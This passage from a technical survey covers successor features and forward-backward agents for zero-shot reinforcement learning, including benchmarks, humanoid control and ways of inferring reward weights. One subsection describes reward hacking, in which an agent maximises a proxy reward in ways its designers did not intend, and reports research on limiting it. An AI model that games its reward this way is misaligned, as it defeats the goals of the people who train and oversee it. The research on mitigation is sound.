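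Zheng and colleagues compared the methods in ten simulated domains, two of which used camera images. Some domains had tasks such as walking and running and used data from exploratory agents. The others came from OGBench, a collection of goal-reaching tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze or an arm moves objects. They report that one-step FB improved zero-shot performance by 24% on average. It scored higher than FB in eight domains and lower in two, and had the best or nearly the best score of all the methods in five. Most of the gains were small. The largest was on the quadruped, where the average score rose from 246 to 645.

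Two other groups got less favourable results with one-step FB. In *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (Stojanovic and Proutiere, 2026), one-step FB reached 35% of the goals in a medium-sized maze, while FB reached 47%. In a maze with teleporters, one-step FB reached 8% and FB 25%. The two were about equal in a large maze. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran the released code for one-step FB on a broader set of tasks, where it averaged 216 on the movement tasks and reached 14% of the goals in OGBench. They list scores of 648 and 39% for FB, taken from an earlier paper.

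The choice of baseline explains part of this disagreement. Zheng and colleagues wrote all the methods from scratch because published results were inconsistent. Their version of FB scored 400 on the walker, whereas Yao and colleagues list 812. Differences in data and settings could also matter. One-step FB is clearly easier to train to its own solution, but the evidence that it performs better than FB is weak.

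Yao and colleagues' own method can work well even though it predicts only recorded behaviour. It scores a sequence of eight actions by assuming that the agent will then behave as in the recordings. A separate network, trained to imitate the recordings, proposes 16 such sequences. The agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, then repeats the process. This raised the share of goals reached in OGBench from 3% to 39%. On the movement tasks, a variant that also adjusts the proposals to increase their scores raised the average from 58 to 655.

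The method works because the agent only has to rank the proposals. Rewards during the first eight steps don't depend on what the agent does later. Its wrong assumption about later behaviour affects the ranking only if the resulting error differs between the states where the sequences end, and discounting reduces that effect. The method never succeeded when the arm had to move two cubes, but most of the other methods succeeded no more than 5% of the time on that task.

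### Benchmark results since 2022

Touati and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2022. They trained FB and universal successor features with ten kinds of features on recorded data, then tested them on 13 simulated movement and navigation tasks. They compared the results with those of TD3, a standard algorithm trained separately for each task on the same data with the rewards included. With good data, FB reached 85% of TD3's score without training on the tasks. Laplacian eigenfunctions came close, but most other features gave inconsistent results.

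FB no longer has a clear lead. The scores below, listed by Yao and colleagues, come from the paper that introduced *TD-JEPA*, a method that learns features and long-run predictions of them together. HILP learns features whose distances correspond to the number of steps between states. RLDP (regularized latent dynamics prediction), from Jajoo and colleagues, learns features by predicting the next state's features.

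| Method | Average score on movement tasks | Goals reached in OGBench |
|---|---|---|
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 38% |
| FB | 648 | 39% |
| HILP | 620 | 38% |
| RLDP | 610 | 27% |
| Laplacian eigenfunctions | 591 | 15% |

The averages combine very different results on individual tasks. In one maze with exploratory data, FB reached 52% of the goals and TD-JEPA reached 20%. On a task where an arm had to move a single cube, HILP succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 50% for FB and 34% for TD-JEPA. Laplacian features did much worse on goal-reaching tasks than on movement tasks, perhaps because a reward at a single place is hard to express with slowly changing patterns.

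RLDP did better in tests by Jajoo and colleagues, who developed it. Averaged over 16 movement tasks, it scored about 586 and FB about 576. FB scored far higher when the walker had to flip (977 to 493), but RLDP led when the quadruped had to jump (733 to 567). RLDP also beat the other methods on five of six tasks whose recordings covered only a narrow range of behaviour. Jajoo and colleagues attribute this to how it learns features. FB's training loss uses predictions about actions π_z would take, which may not appear in the recordings, whereas RLDP learns its features only from recorded actions.

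Distant goals remain difficult. In Stojanovic and Proutiere's experiments, FB's success rate fell from 47% in the medium maze to 21% in the large one and 0% in the giant one. They suggest that successor representations may be most reliable over short distances, and they propose an agent that heads for a nearby subgoal and then switches to the policy for its final goal. They show how to calculate this agent's expected visits from ordinary successor measures, so it doesn't need to learn new predictions for each combination of subgoal and final goal. The method reached 87% of the goals in the medium maze and 66% in the large one, but only 1% in the giant one. Its low-level policy alone reached 70% in the medium maze and 37% in the large one, so subgoals account for only part of the gain. Adding subgoals to ordinary FB made little difference.

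### FB-CPR and a simulated human body

A human-shaped body is much harder to control than a walker with a few joints. Random exploration mostly makes it fall over, and the FB training loss does not favour useful behaviour over useless behaviour. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with *FB-CPR* (CPR stands for "conditional policy regularization"), which keeps the agent's behaviour close to recordings of people.

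The body has 24 rigid parts, and an action consists of 69 numbers. The training set contains 8,902 recordings, about 29 hours in total, of people walking, dancing and doing everyday activities. The recordings show positions but not the muscle forces or motor commands behind them, so the agent can't copy the actions.

FB-CPR first turns each motion into a task vector by averaging B over its states. A second network, the *discriminator*, then learns to tell whether a state came from the motion with a given task vector or from the agent following π_z with the same vector. The agent earns an extra reward for states that look like the recorded motion, and its policy maximizes

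F(s,a,z)·z + αQ_D(s,a,z)

where Q_D is the long-run value of this extra reward and α sets its importance. The agent practises in the simulator as it learns. Its task vectors come from a mixture of recorded motions, states it has visited and uniformly drawn directions.

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the trained FB-CPR agent on 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and 990 motions held out from training. For comparison, they trained TD3 from scratch on each reward and each pose. FB-CPR earned 61% as much reward as TD3 on the reward tasks, and it reached 48% of the poses, compared with 98% for TD3. It followed 83% of the held-out motions, while a specialist algorithm trained separately on each motion followed 94%. A larger version of FB-CPR earned 72% as much reward as TD3 and reached 66% of the poses.

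FB-CPR earned about 152 on the reward tasks, compared with 106 for the other method that could handle all three kinds of task without retraining. A planner that didn't have to learn its own model earned more, about 179, but needed at least 30 minutes for an episode of 300 steps. FB-CPR needed 12 seconds, including the time to compute z.

The agent's ability to pursue rewards depended on more than imitation. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed F·z from the policy's objective, the agent did worse at both earning rewards and following motions. They also trained FB without the discriminator on all 30 million transitions that FB-CPR had collected, and it performed much worse. Even a large and varied dataset therefore did not replace guiding the agent while it practised.

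### What human motion data add and exclude

A reward function usually leaves much of the desired behaviour unstated. A reward for moving forward at a certain speed doesn't specify what the arms should do, so TD3 can learn any posture that earns reward. FB-CPR learned some of these unstated preferences from motion data. Tirinzoni and colleagues showed videos of both agents to 50 people, who judged them about equally successful on the reward tasks, although TD3 had earned more reward. The viewers found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 more human-like in 4%.

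But those preferences apply to every goal, because changing z changes the first part of the policy's objective and leaves the part that favours human motion in place. FB-CPR has difficulty with behaviour far from the recordings, such as moving along the ground, and some of its movements when falling or standing look unnatural. Tirinzoni and colleagues also removed all motions that involved objects, and the agent senses only its own body, so it can't find its way around a room or pick something up, whatever task vector it receives.

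In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) brought the method to a real robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 controllable joints. The agent trained in simulation on 40 motions, each several minutes long and adapted to the robot's proportions. Li and colleagues varied the simulated masses and friction and added sensor noise and pushes, so that the policies would tolerate differences between the simulator and the real robot. The policy received a short history of the robot's sensor readings and actions, because the real robot's sensors can't measure its full state.

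These changes reduced performance in simulation. Compared with an idealized version that had full information and unvarying physics, BFM-Zero earned 26% less reward on reward tasks, and was 11% less accurate at reaching poses but only 2% less accurate at following motions. Li and colleagues think performance fell more on the reward tasks partly because their rewards were sparse. z may also have been less reliable because it was computed from a small sample of the varied data. For one of the reward functions they examined, a few samples led to very poor behaviour.

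With a single trained model, the real robot followed dances and sports movements, moved between target poses, and responded to rewards for walking speed, arm height and crouching. Adding two rewards made it walk backwards with its arms raised. When people kicked or pushed it, it stepped to regain its balance, and after they pulled it to the ground, it stood up and returned to its target pose. Li and colleagues showed these abilities on selected tasks and gave no success rates for the real robot, so we can't compare its reliability with the simulated results.

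BFM-Zero also has fixed penalties for behaviour that could damage the robot, such as pushing a joint to its limit. The policy is trained to maximize the sum of three parts: the value of the current goal, the resemblance to human motion and the avoidance of these penalties. Only the first part represents the goal specified by z. An operator can request a new speed or pose without retraining the policy, but would probably have to retrain it to produce movements that the other two parts discourage.

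## Turning a new goal into reward weights

A pre-trained agent can pursue a new goal as soon as someone has expressed that goal as a list of numbers, called reward weights. Sometimes people already know the weights. For example, a producer can read them off a price list. More often, people can only judge how good particular states are, and the weights have to be worked out from those judgements.

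### Fitting weights to labelled rewards

The usual method is linear regression. We take a sample of recorded states, label each with its reward under the new goal, and look for the weights that predict the labels with the smallest average squared error. The solution is

w = (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E[φr]

where E averages over the sample. E[φr] measures how strongly each feature goes along with reward. E[φφᵀ] is a table of how often the features occur together, and multiplying by its inverse removes the credit that a feature gets only for accompanying another one.

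Suppose a delivery robot has two features. The first is 1 when it drops off a parcel, the second is 1 when its hatch is open, and each is 0 otherwise. Each delivery earns a reward of 1, and nothing else is rewarded. The sample contains three equally common kinds of moment: nothing happens (0, 0), the hatch is open without a delivery (0, 1), and the robot delivers a parcel through the open hatch (1, 1). Each feature coincides with reward in a third of the sample, so E[φr] is (1/3, 1/3), which on its own would weight both features equally. Multiplying by the inverse of E[φφᵀ] corrects for the moments when the hatch was open without a delivery, and gives w = (1, 0).

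Ollivier points out that the matrix E[φφᵀ] doesn't depend on the reward, so the agent can compute it in advance and needs reward labels only to estimate E[φr]. The forward-backward formula z = E[B r] is the same regression with a rescaled version of B as the features.

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers usually label about 50,000 recorded states for each goal. This takes almost no effort in a simulator if the reward is a formula. It takes a lot of work if a person has to judge each state from a camera image, and it is impossible if the owner of the recordings won't share them.

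### From wrong weights to wrong behaviour

If the weights are off by Δw, the score of an action is off by ψ(s,a)·Δw. An error that raises or lowers all scores equally does not change which action the agent picks. The agent picks a worse action over a better one only if the errors in their scores differ by more than the gap between their true scores.

In the three-room maze with rewards of 10, 0 and 5, going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 4.5. If the agent estimates the reward in room A as 6 instead of 10, it values going left at 5.4 and still goes left. If it estimates 4, it values going left at only 3.6, so it goes right and gets half the reward it could have had.

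Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove a general bound:

lost value ≤ (difference in visits) × (largest error in the reward)

The first factor adds up, over all states, how much expected discounted visits differ between the best policy for the estimated reward and the best policy for the true reward. The proof uses the fact that the first policy does at least as well as the second under the estimated reward. The first policy can therefore do worse under the true reward only because of states where the two rewards differ and the two policies' expected discounted visits also differ.

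With the estimate of 6, both policies go left, so their visits are the same and the bound is 0. With the estimate of 4, the visits differ by 3.8 in total and the reward error is 6, so the bound is 22.8, compared with a true loss of 4.5. The bound for generalized policy improvement depends only on the distance between weights, so a large error gives a large bound even when it does not change the policy. Tu and colleagues' bound also covers rewards outside the span of the features, where no choice of weights removes the reward error.

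### Two features that always occur together

Now suppose that in the robot's sample the hatch is never open without a delivery. The features are then always (0, 0) or (1, 1), so the table E[φφᵀ] has no inverse. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the labels perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). A common tie-breaker is to choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are (0.5, 0.5).

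If the next delivery is ten steps away and γ = 0.9, it scores 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, under any of these weights. With a weight of 0.5 on the open hatch, opening it now scores 0.5, and keeping it open forever scores 5. The robot therefore stands still with its hatch open and earns no reward, even though its successor features are exactly right and its weights reproduce every label. More data of the same kind would not help, but a single label of 0 for an open hatch without a delivery would leave (1, 0) as the only exact fit.

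### Finding out the goal by exploring

If there is no labelled sample, the agent has to try behaviours and observe the rewards. It can choose which to try by tracking which weights are still uncertain. Let V be the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all states for which the agent has seen a reward. The uncertainty in the return of a behaviour with successor features ψ is then proportional to √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ).

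After 100 deliveries, this quantity is about 0.10 for another delivery, with ψ = (1, 1), and 0.71 for only opening the hatch, with ψ = (0, 1). The second value is larger because the deliveries give a good estimate of the sum of the two weights but no information about their difference.

Rupf and colleagues use this in a method called OpTI-BFM. At each step, the agent looks for the task vector z with the highest value of

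ψ(s,z)·ŵ + β√(ψ(s,z)ᵀV⁻¹ψ(s,z))

where ŵ is its current estimate of the weights and β sets how much it values uncertain behaviour. The robot would soon open its hatch, since that looks both rewarding and uncertain. Ten steps with an open hatch and no reward would change its estimates from about (0.5, 0.5) to (0.91, 0.08). (They don't reach 1 and 0 because the identity matrix in V pulls the weights slightly toward zero.)

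Rupf and colleagues tested the method with a forward-backward agent on twelve tasks for a simulated walker, cheetah and quadruped. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, the agent performed as well as one whose task vector came from 50,000 labelled states. When the target speed changed during an episode, the agent could keep up only if it gave old observations less weight.

They also prove that, if the agent updates z once per episode, its total shortfall after n episodes grows no faster than roughly d√n, where d is the number of features, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes perfect successor features and policies, and a reward that is a linear combination of the features plus random noise. In the experiments, updating z at every step worked faster, but the proof doesn't cover this.

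In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), Bagot, Lefort and Matignon tried nearly the same rule on a grid of 81 squares with nine features. The agent could act optimally after about 100 to 150 steps, more than the 81 observations needed to label every square. When each feature marked a region, the agent entered every region but didn't visit every square, because any square in a region gave it the same information. This saves time if the reward is the same throughout each region, but the agent may never find a reward in an unvisited corner.

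### Searching for a better task vector

Even with plenty of labels, regression may not select the best policy the agent has learned. Squared error counts every labelled state equally, so if rewarding states are rare, the fit mostly reflects the unrewarding ones. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a ring-shaped area where most of the data lie near the inner edge. When the reward formed a cross, a square or two circles, the standard forward-backward formula produced a blurred version that fitted the dense part of the data.

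Adding features can make this worse. Tu and colleagues trained agents with different numbers of features on a medium-sized maze, keeping the number of labelled states fixed. With weights from regression, the success rate fell from 74% with 50 features to 9% with 500. Adjusting the weights after the regression kept the success rate at about 80% or above. The larger agents therefore had good policies that the regression weights failed to select.

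Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, search for better task vectors by trial and error. They leave the networks unchanged and adjust only z, which has at most a few hundred numbers, while the policy network has millions. Their method LoLA tries several vectors close to the current one, runs each for a fixed number of steps, and uses the stored successor features to estimate the reward after that. It then moves z toward the vectors that did best. LoLA has to return the environment to earlier states, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible with a real robot. A second method, ReLA, trains a small extra network to predict the value of the part of the reward that the features miss.

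Sikchi and colleagues report improvements of 10–40% over the regression's policies on 64 movement and navigation tasks. Tu and colleagues found no such gains on OGBench, where rewards are sparse. They gave LoLA and ReLA 20 episodes per task and averaged the results over five kinds of features. Regression alone reached 28.7% of the goals, LoLA 27.7% and ReLA 20.8%. The small number of episodes may partly explain the difference, since Sikchi and colleagues trained for 300.

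Two methods search without new interaction, though they still need labelled states. Asadulaev and colleagues use the forward-backward networks to estimate how often the policy for each candidate z would visit the recorded states, and so how much reward it would earn. They then adjust z to increase the estimated reward. The average score on 16 movement tasks rose from 593 to 627. On OGBench they report a small gain, from 45% to 47%, but Tu and colleagues found no gain on a similar set of tasks (40.2%, compared with 40.8% for regression).

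Tu and colleagues' own method, BLS, starts from the regression's weights and widens the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states, with a penalty for moving too far from the original fit. It raised the average success rate on OGBench from 28.7% to 35.1%. For TD-JEPA features the rate rose from 33% to 45%, and for forward-backward features from 41% to 45%. BLS also improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks, though mostly by smaller amounts. The method assumes that a policy will be good if the weights rank states correctly, which Tu and colleagues describe as an empirical observation rather than a theorem.

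A task vector z fitted by regression estimates what each feature is worth. These searches instead choose whichever z produces the best behaviour when given to this particular agent, so people can no longer read it as a description of the goal.

### Learning from demonstrations

People who can't state a reward may still be able to show what they want. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and successor features simplify part of the problem. If an expert's successor features are ψᴱ and the agent's are ψ, the agent falls short of the expert by (ψᴱ − ψ)·w, where w is the vector of reward weights. If the agent matches the expert's successor features, the shortfall is 0 for every w, so it does as well as the expert without knowing the weights.

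Earlier methods are usually adversarial: one part of the system searches for the reward that best separates the agent from the expert, and the agent learns to do well on that reward. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) instead updates the policy directly to match the agent's successor features to the expert's. The argument requires the expert's true reward to be a linear combination of the features. Nobody can check this without knowing the reward, so the method learns features during training and relies on them being rich enough to represent it.

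Matching the expert would stop the delivery robot from idling with its hatch open, because the expert never did that. But we still could not tell whether the expert cared about the parcels or the hatch. If someone redesigned the robot to deliver parcels without opening the hatch, we could not tell from the demonstrations whether it should.

### Goals with several parts

When a goal combines conflicting objectives, such as speed and energy use, a user can state a preference as a list of weights p, one for each objective. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turn preferences into task vectors for a forward-backward agent. Let R be the list of rewards for the separate objectives. Then

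z = E[B (R·p)] = E[B Rᵀ] p

The matrix E[B Rᵀ] is the same for every user, so the agent can compute it once and then needs only one multiplication for each new preference.

With two objectives, all these task vectors lie in a single plane, a tiny part of the space of possible vectors. Chen and colleagues found that practising only on that plane gave the agent too little variety, while the usual method of drawing vectors from all directions wasted effort on irrelevant goals. So they compute each task vector z from a small random batch of data, which scatters the vectors around the relevant ones. The agent also learns from the actual rewards during training, so this is not reward-free learning.

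On simulated robots with two to five objectives, the method beat or roughly matched specialist methods on every task, and did far better than the standard forward-backward agent. Its performance dropped only slightly when Chen and colleagues trained it on just a few preferences (each objective alone, plus an equal mix), whereas the two strongest competitors got much worse. An agent trained on two objectives for a hopping robot could also handle extra ones, such as jump height, without retraining.

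A weighted sum lets a large gain in one objective make up for any loss in another. Users who want to rule that out can set a limit, such as spending at most five steps in a danger zone. Girstl and colleagues, whose agent has one set of successor features with separate weights for reward and cost, enforce the limit by putting a price λ on cost. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

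ψ(s,a)·w_reward − λ ψ(s,a)·w_cost

After each episode, λ rises in proportion to how far the cost exceeded the limit, or falls if the cost was below it. The agent uses λ only to choose actions, so the predictions stay valid when λ changes.

Suppose a direct route earns a reward of 9 at a cost of 8, and a detour earns 7 at a cost of 2. The agent prefers the detour once λ exceeds 1/3. If λ starts at 0 and rises or falls by 0.1 for each unit of cost above or below a limit of 5, two direct trips raise it to 0.3 and then 0.6. The agent then takes the detour, which lowers λ to 0.3, so it goes back to the direct route. From then on it alternates between the two, and its average cost is exactly 5, but every second trip breaks the limit.

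Girstl and colleagues therefore counted a trip as a success only if the agent reached the goal and stayed within the limit. In a one-room maze, their agent succeeded about 70% of the time, while the best standard methods exceeded 80%. It was the only agent to exceed 60% with two rooms and 30% with three. They tuned their own method but ran the standard ones with default settings, so the comparison favours theirs. A version with λ in the learned reward did much worse in the two-room maze at first, but could catch up with enough extra training.

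Girstl and colleagues also swapped the safe and penalized areas of the maze, and the agent still found an acceptable route. Further training of the whole network sometimes made performance worse, unless the feature network had already been exposed to random observations from the whole maze. They suspect that without this exposure, the agent lacked good features for places it had always avoided.

### Reward hacking with a correlated proxy

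So far, the labels have been correct, even when incomplete. In practice, designers often use a *proxy*, a reward that only approximates what they want. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent earns a high proxy reward by behaving in ways its designers didn't intend. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies how to limit the harm from reward hacking.

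Liu and colleagues start from a reference policy that people already consider acceptable. The proxy and the true reward have a correlation of c in the states this policy visits. The two rewards can differ in any way in other states, and an agent that maximizes the proxy may go there. Reward hacking here means that the new policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues look for the policy that does best under the worst reward function consistent with c.

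We can think of the true reward as c times the proxy plus √(1 − c²) times something unrelated to it, with everything scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. In the worst case, the unrelated part works against the new policy as much as possible. The policy's guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is then

c·P − √(1 − c²) · √(D − P²)

where P is the policy's average proxy reward and D measures how far its visits depart from those of the reference policy. Suppose c is 0.4 and P is 2. If D is 4.5, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.15. If D is 5, it is about −0.12, so the same proxy reward could conceal a loss.

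This worst case can be too pessimistic because it allows rewards that nobody would have. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the search for the worst case covers only a few weights instead of a separate reward for every state and action. For this case, Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the worst non-negative weights.

Suppose we allow every pair of non-negative weights that fits the delivery robot's labels, which means every pair that adds up to 1. Standing with the hatch open has its lowest score, 0, under the weights (1, 0). The delivery ten steps away scores 0.39 under every allowed pair. A robot that maximizes its worst-case score therefore delivers the parcel, even though the data don't determine which feature matters.

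Liu and colleagues tested the general version in simulations including traffic control, pandemic policy and language-model training. They left the linear version out of the language-model task, where the reward has only one feature. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded vehicle speed, while the true reward was based on commuting time. Both versions had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy, and they remained competitive on the true reward. Designers could also use the worst-case weights to see which features a policy was most vulnerable to.

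The linear version did best when the worst-case reward used the features it had trained with. When the test used features from the true reward that were missing from the proxy, the linear version's performance declined, while the general version's barely changed. In the pandemic task, the true reward included a political cost that the proxy left out, and no choice of weights on the proxy's features can guard against such an omission.

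The guarantee also requires the designer to know c, which depends on the unknown true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, but they acknowledge there is no principled way to choose c. The guarantee covers only policies that keep to states and actions the reference policy sometimes reaches, because the worst-case reward anywhere else can be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues trained each robust policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, so an agent can't get this protection just by swapping its weights.

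Successor features are equally valid for every set of weights, so an agent can't use them to detect that its weights are wrong. The agent can replace its weights instantly, but whether the new ones are correct depends on the labels, demonstrations and assumptions used to derive them.

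## What successor predictions keep and lose compared with a one-step model

An agent that has the right weights for a new goal still relies on predictions it learned earlier. A one-step model describes what each action does, whereas successor predictions mix facts about the environment with facts about the agent's own policy. The agent can plan for any goal if it can separate the two again, but otherwise its knowledge is only as useful for a new goal as its old policies are.

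### Recovering the dynamics from visit counts

With a full table of counts, the agent can separate them. The visits that follow an action consist of the next state plus everything the policy visits from there:

M(s,a,·) = T(·|s,a)(I + γM)

M(s,a,·) is the row of counts for action a in state s, T(·|s,a) is the row of probabilities for the next state, and M is the table of counts under the policy. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of I + γM gives the dynamics:

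T(·|s,a) = M(s,a,·)(I + γM)⁻¹

The inverse always exists, because I + γM is the inverse of I − γT, where T is the policy's transition matrix. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) derives the same result for counts that include the starting state. Each set of transition probabilities corresponds to exactly one set of counts.

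In the three-room maze, the counts after going left are 1 for the junction and 0.9 for room A. The formula subtracts any visits that earlier visits account for. The policy always goes from the junction to A, so the one visit to the junction accounts for all 0.9 visits to A. This leaves only the visit to the junction, so going left leads there with probability 1. The row for turning to B contains only one visit, to B, so that turn leads to B.

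When A and B swapped rewards, the agent using this table went right and earned 4.5 instead of 9. It could have recovered the transitions from the table and planned with them, which would have led it left and then to B.

The agent can recover one-step transitions from its successor counts only if it keeps separate counts for every action, including those its policy never takes. With one row per state, the formula gives transitions averaged over the policy's choices, which leaves out the turn to B. Recovery also requires inverting the table, which takes about a trillion steps for 10,000 states with the usual method, compared with 400 million for one planning sweep. Finally, the counts must be accurate. With γ = 0.99, each row adds up to 100 in a task that never ends, while the transition probabilities from a state add up to 1. An error of 1% of the row's total can therefore be as large as the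 entire probability the agent is trying to recover.

### What a few features leave out

In an environment with 10,000 states, each action in each state has 10,000 transition probabilities, one for each possible next state, but an agent with 20 successor features stores only 20 numbers for that action. *BeJEPA* (2026), which applies such predictions to humanoid control, describes them as compressing repeated application of the policy's transitions into one feature vector. Very different transitions can produce the same vector.

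Lehnert and Littman give an example with two starting states, X and Y. From X, the agent always moves to a state that gives a reward of 0.5 on every step. From Y, it moves with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every step or to one that gives no reward. Suppose the features are (1, 0) for the state with reward 1, (0, 1) for the state with no reward, and (0.5, 0.5) for the state with reward 0.5. The expected features after X and Y are then identical at every step, and so are the successor features.

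This does no harm as long as only the reward weights change, because X and Y have the same value for every reward in the span. But suppose someone blocks the path from Y to the state with reward 0, so that Y always leads to the state with reward 1. Y now has twice the value of X. An agent with a one-step model can compute this after one correction to the model. An agent with only the successor features can't, because they don't record that Y led to two different states.

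### Successor features that double as a model

Compression doesn't have to destroy everything a planner needs. Lehnert and Littman add a condition to the usual definition: the successor features of each action must be a linear function of the current features, ψ(s,a) = φ(s)F_a, with one matrix F_a per action. For a policy that acts at random, and counting the current state's features as well, the matrices then satisfy

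F_a = I + γG_aF̄

where F̄ is the average of F_a over the actions and G_a predicts the next state's features from the current ones. This is the equation for visit counts again, with features in place of states. An agent can solve it for G_a if F̄ has an inverse, and then has a one-step model of its features.

With this model and the reward weights, the agent can predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions, including sequences its old policy would never produce. Lehnert and Littman call such features *reward-predictive* and prove that they are enough to predict the value of every policy that uses them to choose actions. In a grid of nine squares where only entering the right-hand column earned a reward, the learned features grouped the squares by column. Three groups were enough because the row never affected future rewards.

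Features that predict only the value of one policy can group together states that need different actions. Lehnert and Littman construct two states that have equal values under random behaviour but different best actions. An agent that treats them as one state has to choose the same action in both, so it can't act optimally.

They also trained both kinds of model, using 80 features, on a grid of 100 squares with a goal and a puddle to avoid. The successor-feature model predicted rewards along random sequences of 200 actions about as well as the linear one-step model did. Using 80 features for 100 squares is fairly light compression, so the result is weak evidence about agents with a few dozen features and thousands of states.

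Most successor features in use don't meet the linear condition. They resemble model-free learning in how agents learn them and in being tied to one policy, but they keep reward separate, as model-based learning does.

### Predictions about states and predictions about observations

So far we have assumed that the agent knows which state it is in, but often it doesn't. Suppose a robot stands in front of one of two doors that look identical, but only one is locked. "In front of the locked door" is a state in a one-step model or a table of visit counts, but the robot can't tell from its camera whether it is in that state.

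A *predictive state representation* uses predictions about *tests* instead of naming hidden states. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability that the agent would make those observations if it took those actions, given what has happened so far. For the test "push, and the door opens", the robot's prediction starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 if the robot pushes and the door stays shut. The prediction then contains all the information the robot would have gained from knowing which door it faced.

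In a larger environment, the agent tracks a core set of tests from which it can calculate the probability of any other test. Since tests specify actions rather than a policy, a complete set is a full model of everything the agent can observe. The agent can use these predictions to plan for a new goal, as long as the goal depends on its actions and observations.

A *general value function* predicts the sum of a signal under a given policy, with a given rule for discounting or stopping. An ordinary value function uses reward as the signal. The successor representation has one general value function for each state, and successor features have one for each feature. But an agent can use a different policy and stopping rule for each prediction. For example, a robot could predict how much battery it will use going straight to the charger, and how soon it will bump into something if it drives forward.

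| Scheme | What the agent predicts | Terms of the prediction | Depends on a policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model | Probability of each next state | States | No |
| Successor representation | Discounted visits to each state | States | Yes |
| Successor features | Discounted sums of chosen features | Features, which may come from observations | Yes |
| Predictive state representation | Probability of passing each test | Actions and observations | No |
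| General value functions | Sums of chosen signals | Any signal, including sensor readings | Yes, one for each prediction |

Observable features don't by themselves solve the problem of hidden states. Successor features can predict what a camera will record, but ψ(s,a) still takes a state as input. If the agent can't identify its state, it needs a memory of recent observations or some other summary of its history.

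The designer's choice of predictions determines how much a collection of general value functions captures. If γ is 0 and the signal marks a single next state, the prediction after an action is one entry in a one-step model. An agent with enough of these predictions has the whole model, while an agent with only a few long-run totals has the same gaps as successor features.

### Why one blocked passage spoils many predictions

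Suppose rooms A, B and C hold rewards of 10, 6 and 5. The agent goes left and then to A, a path worth 9. Then something blocks the way into A, so an agent that tries to enter stays at the junction.

In a one-step model, one row is now wrong. In the table of counts, the rows for turning to A and for going left at the start are both wrong, and the second still predicts 0.9 visits to A. In a longer maze, the counts would be wrong for every state from which the policy would have reached A. Russek and colleagues simulated this by placing an agent next to a new barrier, letting it learn that the way was closed, and then returning it to the start. The agent headed straight for the barrier because only the counts next to the barrier had changed.

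The errors have a simple structure. Let N = I + γM, and suppose that only the transitions from state j have changed. If δ is the change in that state's row of the policy's transition matrix, a standard matrix identity gives the corrected table:

N_new = N + γN(·,j)δN / (1 − γδN(·,j))

The column N(·,j) lists the expected visits to the changed state j from each starting state. The correction to each row of N is the same list of numbers multiplied by that row's entry in this column. The error in a stored prediction is therefore proportional to how often the agent expected to visit j from that starting state.

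Piray and Daw point out that an agent can use an identity of this kind to update its table without relearning it. For 10,000 states and one changed row, this takes at most a few hundred million steps, compared with about a trillion for recomputing the table from scratch. But they add that updating successor counts isn't enough for replanning. In the maze, the corrected counts still assume the old policy, which would keep walking into the barrier, so going left scores 0. The agent goes right and earns 4.5, although going left and then to B would earn 5.4.

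Replay can correct both the counts and the policy. When Russek and colleagues gave the replaying agent described earlier enough replay, it also found the way around the barrier. It replayed recent transitions more often, so new experience gradually replaced the old. With too little replay, it could still find a newly placed reward but failed when the route was blocked. An agent that used the same limited replay to update ordinary values failed both tests.

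An agent that repairs its counts this way also has to store individual transitions, either in memory or in a one-step model. The counts save time when the agent makes a decision, but they don't replace that detailed knowledge of the environment.

### Inferring which dynamics apply

A robot that repeatedly faces the same few kinds of change, such as different winds or floor surfaces, could learn predictions for each in advance and then work out which ones apply. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) show in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* that training a forward-backward agent on data from several environments is not enough to give it this ability.

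In one experiment, the doors in a grid changed position between episodes. From the same square, the agent had to go one way in some layouts and the opposite way in others. The forward network received only the square, the action and the task vector, so it averaged the visits over all the layouts. The resulting policy suited none of them, not even those in the training data.

Bobrin and colleagues add a network that takes a short, reward-free sample of transitions and summarizes the current dynamics as a vector h. The order of the transitions does not affect h. The forward network takes h as an extra input, while the backward network stays the same for all environments. Giving h to the backward network as well made performance worse. In a second version, the agent also trains on task vectors close to h, so that the policies for different dynamics occupy separate regions and interfere less.

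Tests included rooms with varying layouts and a four-legged robot in varying winds. The new methods earned up to twice as much reward as the alternatives and worked with layouts and winds absent from training. The agent needs a short exploratory run in a new environment before it can act well. Its ability to generalize depends on the training data, so an agent that has learned about different winds may not recognize a broken leg.

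### Separate weights for the dynamics

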